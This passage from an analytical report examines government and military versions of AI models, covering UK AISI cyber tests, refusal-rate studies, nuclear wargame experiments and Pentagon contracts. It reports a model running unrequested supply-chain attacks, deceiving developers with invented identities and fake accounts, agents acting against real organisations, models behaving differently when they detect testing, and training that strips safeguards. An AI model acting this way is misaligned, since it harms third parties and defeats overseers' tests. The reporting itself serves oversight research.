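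Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a safeguard that seems more likely to carry over to government versions, because a customer who receives the weights receives a model that never learned the material. UK AISI examined this method on open-weight protein models and found it effective but not necessarily durable against further training. A government might therefore undo the protection by retraining such a model on the missing material.

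The autumn's most widely reported safeguards result is easy to misread because it comes from a simulated security test with the model's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block attacks, turned off. UK AISI ran the test before GPT-6 Astra's release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people will install, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had asked for such an attack. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to put everything outside the local test environment off limits.

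The 29.2% and 6.3% figures compare two models, both tested without filters, so they don't measure the filters' effect. To measure that, UK AISI would have had to run Astra with the classifiers on as well and count the attacks in both conditions. The difference might be large, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. The tests were also simulated, and UK AISI thinks the model may have behaved differently because it had noticed signs that the environment wasn't real.

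The ranking of the two models also varies between tests. In OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary work with Codex, its coding agent, the company's checks flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra did about twice as well as Sol in that test but more than four times as badly in UK AISI's. Both results may be right, since the tasks were very different. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites another UK AISI figure for Astra, up to 12%, in a setup where it was unclear whether the internet was in scope. A government agency's tasks won't closely resemble either test, so it is hard to predict how often a model would exceed its orders there.

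The same filter blocks both attacks that malicious users request and attacks that the model begins unprompted. An agency that wants a model for offensive cyber operations has to turn off or loosen the filter, which also leaves the agency less protected against the model attacking something that no officer chose. UK AISI suggests that isolating and monitoring the model may also be needed, and warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

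In its July test, UK AISI gave agents access to the live internet and ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled. These counts can't isolate the effect of the classifiers either, because the model changed along with the configuration.

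Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would make a cleaner comparison if they are, as they seem to be, one model with different safeguards. Anthropic covered their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a single system card. If both products use the same weights, any difference in what they refuse would have to come from the safeguards. A tester could give both the same several hundred prohibited requests and count the refusals, then give both the same harmless but difficult tasks to check that their abilities match. This would give the best public estimate of how far a developer can change a model's refusals without changing its abilities. The estimate would cover only two commercial products, and a government version could be less restricted than either. However, the US government already has some influence over Mythos 5.1, the less restricted of the two. *GPT-6 Astra goes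 critical and OpenAI keeps the key* states that the government helped to write the access programme for that model's biology capabilities.

### What foreign governments can learn from the tests

Public tests are most useful to network defenders. When UK AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It also advised them to take systems offline if they don't need to be on the internet, and to fix flaws in the rest within hours instead of days. Haigh thought the newest models can probably break into some British organisations on their own, Diario TI reports. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. UK AISI had shared its findings with the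 prime minister before publishing them.

The German telephone company from the earlier example could follow the same advice without access to American secrets. It wouldn't need to know whether the attacker was an American agency, a Russian one or a criminal gang, because the defences are largely the same. The number of attackers is also likely to grow. UK AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, and Haigh expects the abilities seen on Zero Energy to reach such models during 2027. A government without a frontier developer therefore has a strong reason to pay for public testing, even if it never learns anything about classified use. These findings also mean that an American official can no longer plausibly tell Berlin that the technology can't carry out such an operation.

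Warnings from public tests can come late. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, and the Zero Energy results for the same model followed nearly three months later. Testing can also stop. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and resumed most of its testing only around the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. Tests timed around a commercial release may miss that period, but a host government with close ties to the developer may be able to observe it.

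Such tests also don't show whether a government has used a model. UK AISI would have got the same Zero Energy results whether or not an American agency had ever used Astra against a foreign network. The results remove one reason to think this impossible, but they shouldn't otherwise change anyone's estimate of whether it has happened.

Public tests help even less with misuse such as picking out protest organisers. Testers look for rare and dangerous skills, such as finding an unknown flaw in a hardened system, but this misuse involves sorting through posts and travel records, which nobody doubts a government version can do.

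## Experiments on military questions and retrained models

Researchers outside government can't compare Claude Gov with the commercial Claude, but they can retrain a copy of a model whose weights are public for military work, ask both versions the same questions and count the differences in their answers. Other researchers have had public models play national leaders in simulated wars. None of these experiments tested a real government version, so they can show how far two versions of a model may diverge, but not how any agency's model behaves.

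### How often public models refuse soldiers' questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) provides the main count of refusals. It tested 31 public models and three military ones. Everyone on the team works for EdgeRunner AI, which develops the three military models and so has an interest in the result. The paper ends by recommending models built for military use from the ground up.

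US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI assistance. The questions were meant to be realistic, common queries that a model might treat as unsafe. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model then checked whether the response was a refusal, an evasive answer or an admission of ignorance. The team counted blank responses separately because a filter outside the model had probably caused them.

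| Model | Answered | Refused | Evasive, blank or lacking information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, downloadable) | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (gpt-oss-20b with military training) | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
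| EdgeRunner 20B, altered to refuse less | 69.5% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. These rates cover questions that the veterans expected to cause trouble. If most of a headquarters' work is briefing papers and forms, as Kahn says, GPT-5.2 probably refuses far less than 95% of what a soldier might ask it. The scoring also doesn't measure whether an answer was correct.

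Small changes to the questions or the model's mode changed refusal rates considerably. The company had AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and GPT-5.2 refused 80.5% of those. On the original questions, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% in its quick mode and 83.3% when it reasoned before answering. An agency could therefore halve Grok's refusals on these questions by switching to the quick mode, without asking the developer.

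Phrasing also affects whether models answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models answered when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

### What further training does to refusals and accuracy

Military training alone hardly changed how often EdgeRunner's model refused to answer. The original gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of questions, and the version that the company specialised for military work refused 96.7%. The company's EdgeRunner Medium model refused only 33.8%. However, it is based on Mistral Small 3.2, a public model that the company didn't test in its original form, so the lower rate may have come from Mistral and not from the military training.

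The company then altered EdgeRunner 20B specifically to make it refuse less, and measured how this affected its performance on ten other military tests and seven general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions.

| Veterans' questions answered | Average change on military tests | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (before alteration) | – | – |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
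| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (most heavily altered version) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Raising the share of questions answered from 3% to about 70% lowered the model's test scores only slightly, and most of the loss came from raising it further. The most heavily altered version was so damaged that it also answered fewer questions. The version that answered 93.1% did 24% worse on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft but only 4% worse on the company's cyber test. A similar alteration of Google's Gemma 3 12B raised its answer rate from 41.8% to 95.5% and lowered its scores on the general tests by 12.3%, more than twice the loss for EdgeRunner's model at a comparable answer rate.

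One model can refuse 97% of a set of questions while another with the same origin and nearly the same skills refuses 29%. For an overseer, this is the most useful result in the study. A Pentagon document obtained by The Intercept sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft. EdgeRunner's figures suggest that a supplier could cut refusals sharply in response to such a request without making the model much worse.

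The figures don't predict how much accuracy a frontier developer's own military version would lose. EdgeRunner started from a small public model that had already been trained to refuse some requests. Anthropic or OpenAI could train a government version differently from an earlier stage. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that leaving out the refusal training would avoid the losses, but they report no model built this way. EdgeRunner also keeps its military tests private on national security grounds and offers audits only to American service members and civil servants, so a foreign overseer couldn't check the accuracy figures.

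Other research finds that safeguards are more fragile than EdgeRunner's first result implies. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), of the National Research Council Canada, write in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that further training is known to remove a model's safety features even when the training data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four earlier studies for the finding that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade safety.

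It's hard to reconcile these findings with a refusal rate that changed by 0.3 points. gpt-oss-20b's refusals may be harder to train away than those of the models in the other studies, or EdgeRunner's training material may have happened to preserve them. The tests also differ, since most safety tests use requests that nobody should fulfil, while the veterans' questions were legitimate. Whatever the explanation, an overseer who knows only that an agency's model has had extra training can't tell what it now refuses unless somebody tests that version.

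The people who did the training may also not notice the degradation. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that appears to concern image generators, found that output quality often held steady or improved after harmless further training while harmful behaviour returned. A ministry that checked only whether its specialised model did the job well could miss a similar change. If an official says that a government version passed the developer's safety tests, it helps to know whether the testers ran them before or after the last round of training. One test run may not be enough, because Fraser and colleagues found surprising variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up.

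### Models as national leaders

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run simulated nations that could attack one another with anything from hacking to nuclear weapons. The simulations started from a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Several models escalated. A second 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated American-Chinese crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

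Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, extended this work with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one and told only the side whose choice had changed.

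Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield, were used in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In 76% of the games, a model threatened a strategic nuclear strike, the kind aimed at the enemy's homeland. The title of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), also gives a figure of 95%, but that is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures. Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had picked something less extreme. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions.

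The rules of the game explain some of this. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that had only learned how to win would therefore produce a similar record to one that is prone to nuclear escalation in any setting. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings.

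The effect of deadlines is more relevant to government versions. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects from those of the scenarios. Still, a tester who ran only the open-ended games would have reported that the model was restrained. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, in which human raters reward harmless answers, sets a threshold for escalation that pressure can overcome. Outsiders can't check this, but if he is right, a government version with different training could have a different threshold.

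A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of a game that rewards escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, describes a test built on 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, written by specialists in international relations. The researchers varied which real country was being advised, which produced 9,514 prompts, and ran each prompt five times on each of eight models.

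In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, not use. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The experiment can't show whether this reflects sound strategic analysis or bias.

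A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who acted on the first reply would often have received different advice by asking again. Three models gave more nuclear answers when the prompt included sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike. An agency's own instructions could have a similar effect, so copies of a model with the same weights could give different advice.

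This test also included GPT-5.2, and refusals and unusable answers together made up less than 0.5% of every model's responses. GPT-5.2 declined 95% of the veterans' questions, but it would advise a government on nuclear escalation and, in Payne's games, order nuclear strikes. The refusals seem to depend more on whether a request looks like one for dangerous practical instructions than on how much is at stake in the decision. A model's refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it is being used for grave decisions.

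*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 on the law of armed conflict in 90 simulated conflicts. All three models chose civilian objects as targets, breaching the rule that armies must distinguish them from military ones. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. An army that carried out such a choice would be misusing AI by the standard of international law. The simulations show that an unmodified public model can propose unlawful targets, but not how many of those targets would get past a real targeting staff, which is supposed to check for this.

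### What happens when a model knows it is being tested

All these results depend on models behaving the same way in experiments as in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) checked this with 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a war to change another government's policy, and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The leader was given high or low forecasts for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, which makes 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

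That sentence cut average willingness by 13.4 points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2), from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, by between 5.4 and 26.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell the most, from 26.8 to 0.06, so with the sentence in place it rejected war almost regardless of the forecasts.

The sentence also changed which factors most influenced the ratings. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. This happened mainly because success and domestic support lost influence, and there is only weak evidence that civilian deaths gained any.

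Tests that announce themselves may make a model look more reluctant to use force than it would be in a headquarters, where a planning officer is unlikely to begin a request by saying that it tests human values. Most evaluators give less obvious cues than Chupilkin's sentence, and he didn't test subtler ones. But models can pick up cues that nobody intended, as UK AISI suspected when GPT-6 Astra noticed signs that its environment wasn't real. An overseer who obtained a government version for testing would run into the same problem.

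### Games and supervised staff work

Ankit Panda, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that military wargames exist to study human judgment under pressure. They object to reading much into games that models play alone, which yield data about models but very little about a crisis that people control.

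Panda and Reddie aren't surprised that the models escalate. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and the doubts they express in private mostly stay out of the training data. If this explanation is right, a government version trained on secret planning papers might be more cautious than the public one, though no published experiment could check that.

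Staff work also differs from these games in how the model is used. An officer gives it a narrow task rather than asking it to run the country, compares its draft with other sources and discards what looks wrong. A superior then signs the result.

Payne accepts part of this. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about their multiple-choice format. Military planners normally draw up several courses of action for a commander to compare, and a model that helps write the list can influence the decision without making it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, Jensen and colleagues note, have promised in varying terms to leave any decision on nuclear use to people,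 but those commitments don't cover who or what drafts the options.

The reply gives a good reason to care about a model's tendencies, but it doesn't show that they remain after an officer edits the model's work. Kahn's worry about automation bias suggests that some would, while the low agreement between repeated runs suggests that a careful officer who asked several times would notice that the advice was unstable. An experiment could measure this directly by giving only some planning teams a model and comparing the options that reach the commander. The experiments using Payne's, Jensen's and Chupilkin's designs included no human staff.

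Unrealistic tests can also make models look more capable than they are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WARBENCH* that existing tests systematically overestimate what models can do in tactical situations, partly because the tests ignore the legal limits on combat and the weaker computers available in the field. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests the safety of models by military instead of civilian standards. An overseer would need a test like this to judge a government version of a model, because a civilian safety test would count it as a failure when a model accurately answers a soldier's lawful question about explosives.

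## What the contracts say

Contracts are better evidence than experiments of how officials wanted a government version to differ from the public one, because they record what the government asked for and what the developer agreed to. Most are secret. The largest release so far came from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the US public records law. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site obtained them with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

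### The released documents

The pages contain contract paperwork from the four agreements of summer 2025 and from later amendments. The government blacked out much of it, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) links to copies of amendment P00003 to OpenAI's agreement and of a form that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026. The release also includes a 27 February amendment that extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies, so the record is much fuller for OpenAI than for Google or xAI.

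HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, shows that OpenAI's agreement began on 16 June 2025, four weeks before the department announced all four awards. The agreement is an "other transaction", a type of contract exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The department valued it at up to $200 million but committed $1,999,998 at the start. By 31 March 2026, a month after OpenAI's classified deal, the amount formally committed had hardly changed and was still about 1% of the maximum. The end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

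Low spending doesn't prove that the department rarely used OpenAI's models, since it also buys AI in other ways. CDAO's July 2025 announcement listed several, including an Army platform for language models and the Maven system. But the gap between the ceiling and the commitment illustrates why contracts are limited evidence of use. A signed contract shows how the department was allowed to use a model and what work the company promised. It doesn't show whether the department used the model in those ways, or whether an officer did something the contract forbids.

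The parties to a contract can also describe it very differently. The department's notice for the OpenAI award refers to prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI described the same award as a way to improve administration, health care for service members and their families, the use of purchasing data, and cyber defence. Both descriptions may be accurate, but someone who read only OpenAI's announcement wouldn't learn that the contract covered warfighting.

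### What the companies agreed to build in 2025

Under the four agreements, the companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The department didn't specify which missions the awards would support when it announced them (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The contracts give more detail about how the companies and the department would work together.

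All four contracts provide for sharing information in both directions, according to The Intercept. The department could give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would give the department feedback on its AI strategy and briefings on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google would also brief the department on how America's adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings would be classified. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through imagined events.

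The Pentagon hoped this exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. That wording appears in all four contracts and is good evidence that the department wanted more than the public products on a secret network. "Refinement" could mean further training, or only better instructions and tools for a model whose weights stay the same. Which of these the parties meant is not clear from the contracts' visible wording.

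The exchange could also affect the public models. One stated purpose of briefing the companies on missions and threats was to inform the "development / release of technologies". If an army tells a developer which tasks its model does badly, the developer may improve the model for all its customers. A foreign overseer might therefore find traces of military feedback in a commercial model, though they would be hard to distinguish from ordinary improvements.

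Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI claim to have placed on the military. She pointed out that both companies signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" long before they publicly defended their limits on autonomous weapons. The contracts show that the companies set their limits within a programme that already included military autonomy. They don't show a broken promise, because an autonomous system may be an unarmed drone or software that repairs networks, and neither company has ruled out all military autonomy.

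The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that new abilities would not surprise the department. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and said that independent assessment would serve the public better. The companies know their unreleased models better than anyone, so their forecasts have some value. The conflict matters most if the department has no other source to compare those forecasts with.

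OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has two further provisions that bear on oversight. The first embeds OpenAI engineers with the military to help government employees install and use the system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. These engineers could know far more than the company's headquarters about how the military uses the system. The second provision is headed "System Oversight", and the government blacked out all of it. It may give OpenAI a right to monitor the system, or it may only say how the department supervises its own staff. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but they don't include those companies' classified deals, so this is weak evidence that the companies have no similar provision.

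### The order to accept "any lawful use"

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that every use under its award had to follow the company's usage policies. Eight months later it agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes". In between, the department changed the terms it would accept from any supplier.

Hegseth ordered the change in a strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

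This standard removes the company as a separate source of limits, though the military is still bound by the law of armed conflict and the Constitution. Where the law is unclear, the department's own lawyers make the first judgment, often in secret, and a supplier who disagrees can object or leave. The standard also narrows what an overseer can call misuse, because when a developer sets no limits of its own, only violations of domestic or international law count.

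In the memorandum, Hegseth also wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. If the department meets that target, public tests of a new model will soon apply to the version soldiers use, apart from differences in refusals and extra training. He ordered benchmarks for models' "objectivity" to keep out what he called ideological tuning, which gives suppliers another reason to adjust a model before delivery.

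Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where "blockers" slow new technology. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the memorandum's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in a strike. The memorandum is firm evidence of what the department's leadership wanted, but it can't show whether any part of Agent Network works.

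### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The released text of OpenAI's P00003 amendment lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" among the things the company would deliver. It defines Mission Models as OpenAI models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify which requests the department had in mind or how few refusals would count as minimal.

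According to Biddle, The Intercept asked the Pentagon for final, signed contracts and told it to leave out drafts. None of the pages it received is marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the document with this clause was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

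Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then contacted the reporters. He said there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the signed contract. He thought the document might be a draft but wasn't sure. He promised to explain fully how the Pentagon came to clear it for release, but later stopped replying. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

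OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company had never agreed to such wording. He said the department proposed it in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". In September, TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* noted that OpenAI had not published the full contract.

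The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. If P00003 contained the phrase when the parties signed the form on 6 February, and the amendment of 27 February then replaced it, Bliss's statement about "active" contracts would still be true but Evans's would be false. The form shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003, but not that it was the version The Intercept received. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company would be taking a considerable risk by denying a clause that the government might later have to release. But the terms of the request, the missing draft marks and the lawyer's first answer count against that explanation. The signed text of P00003 would show whether it contained the phrase.

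On either account, the Pentagon asked for a model that refuses less, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department. The amendment of 27 February still has the heading about Mission Models, but all the text below it is blacked out. OpenAI therefore probably still agreed to refine models for national security work, but how often those models refuse is unknown.

Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It could also mean that the model refuses fewer legitimate military questions. The public GPT-5.2 declined 95% of the questions that army veterans wrote for EdgeRunner's test, and soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask many of them. OpenAI says it doesn't give the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, but a model with guardrails and safety training could still refuse very little.

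### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI published extracts from its classified agreement on 28 February and added wording on surveillance on 2 March. The company chose the extracts, and the rest of the agreement is not public. The extracts are still the most detailed terms any developer has released for classified work. The table compares the company's public promises with these extracts.

| Subject | What OpenAI promises in public | What the published terms provide |
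|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No independent direction where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| High-stakes automated decisions | No use, for example for "social credit" | No use where the same rules require a person's approval |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
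| Domestic law enforcement | No separate promise | No use except as the law permits |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No use without a new agreement | OpenAI reports the department's assurance but quotes no clause |

As a general rule, the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The same sentence mentions operational requirements, which the department sets itself, and unnamed "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

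The weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. The main department policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A weapon could therefore comply with the directive while doing something that OpenAI's public promise rules out. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* identifies this as the main difference from Anthropic, which wanted bans that held even for uses the government considered legal.

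OpenAI has responded to the worry that the government could change the rules by saying that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The text supports this for one requirement, the testing of autonomous systems, because it cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023. The clause on human control refers to law, regulation and policy in general, without a date. The surveillance terms rely partly on Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence work and which a president can amend without Congress. If the department rewrote a policy and OpenAI objected, a court might have to decide which version applied. Hegseth's board could also waive a policy in a particular case without rewriting it.

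#### Cloud delivery, safeguards and cleared staff

OpenAI supplies its models to the department only through the cloud and doesn't install them on "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model at the edge. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. But a model in a data centre could also pick a target from surveillance images and send the coordinates to an aircraft that steers itself with other software. For that kind of weapon, the limit is again the wording about human control.

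OpenAI also says that it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring around the model, and that running them in the cloud will let it verify that nobody crosses its limits. If that works, OpenAI is in a much stronger position to check how its model is used than Anthropic was with Claude Gov, whose risk scores Anthropic can't see. But the published terms don't give OpenAI's staff a right to read prompts or logs on a classified network, though the blacked-out section on System Oversight may. At the beginning of March, some of the technical protections were still only planned, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026).

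OpenAI's third protection is that engineers with security clearances will work with the department and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". The company doesn't say how many there will be, which requests they will review, or whether they can stop one. An engineer who helps a command use the system every day may notice a serious abuse, but reporting it to OpenAI's management could be difficult because the details would be secret and most managers probably aren't cleared to hear them.

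If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI says, it could end the contract. This remedy depends on the company finding out.

#### The surveillance wording of March 2026

The first version of the agreement barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, criticised the wording in comments to Fortune. He gave the same example as Amodei, of agencies lawfully buying personal data and analysing it with AI. Data that a company sells openly might not count as private information under the clause.

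The new wording bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence specifies that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through buying or using commercially acquired personal data. On its face, this covers Jain's example.

The opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case it adds almost nothing, or merely explain the reason for a ban that goes further than the law. The clause's second sentence favours the wider reading, because buying such data is generally lawful and a ban on illegal surveillance would hardly need to mention it. The department could still argue for the narrower reading, and no court has ruled on the question.

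The word "intentionally" leaves a different gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of a foreign arms dealer, and the answer includes forty Americans. The department could reasonably say that it hadn't meant to monitor them. That claim would be weaker if the analyst then asked for everything about one of the forty. An automated filter can't easily separate these cases, because the purpose of a request is often unclear from its wording. An investigator would need the analyst's instructions, the follow-up questions and the model's output.

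A day after OpenAI published the wording, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on it but not formally signed it. The latest OpenAI amendment that The Intercept describes dates from 27 February, before the change. In September Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the company's public limits. This is the best evidence that the department signed something like the published wording, but Evans didn't release the text.

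Like Anthropic's limit, the clause covers only Americans, so it would not stop the department from using the model to sort a German telephone company's customer call records.

#### The exclusion of the NSA

OpenAI also reported the department's assurance that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the service. This restriction is significant, and the most relevant to Germany, because the National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications. But OpenAI doesn't quote a clause for it, and says that a new agreement could give the agencies access. Outsiders might not learn of such an agreement. The restriction may also not cover intelligence officers who work for combatant commands, since those commands aren't intelligence agencies.

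OpenAI already had a separate contract with US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations and is closely linked to the NSA. HigherGov lists it as a one-year award of $3.5 million from October 2025. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the contract was active when OpenAI published the March update, and that Paul Nakasone, a member of OpenAI's board, formerly led both the command and the NSA. HigherGov describes the work only as "AI platform training", which may mean no more than teaching staff to use the product. The award doesn't contradict the assurance, but a promise in one agreement doesn't automatically bind the department under another. An overseer would have to ask for all of a developer's contracts with the host government, including those with civilian agencies, because an agency such as the FBI would not be using the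 Pentagon's agreement if it used a model to identify protest organisers.

### Google, xAI and the May 2026 agreements

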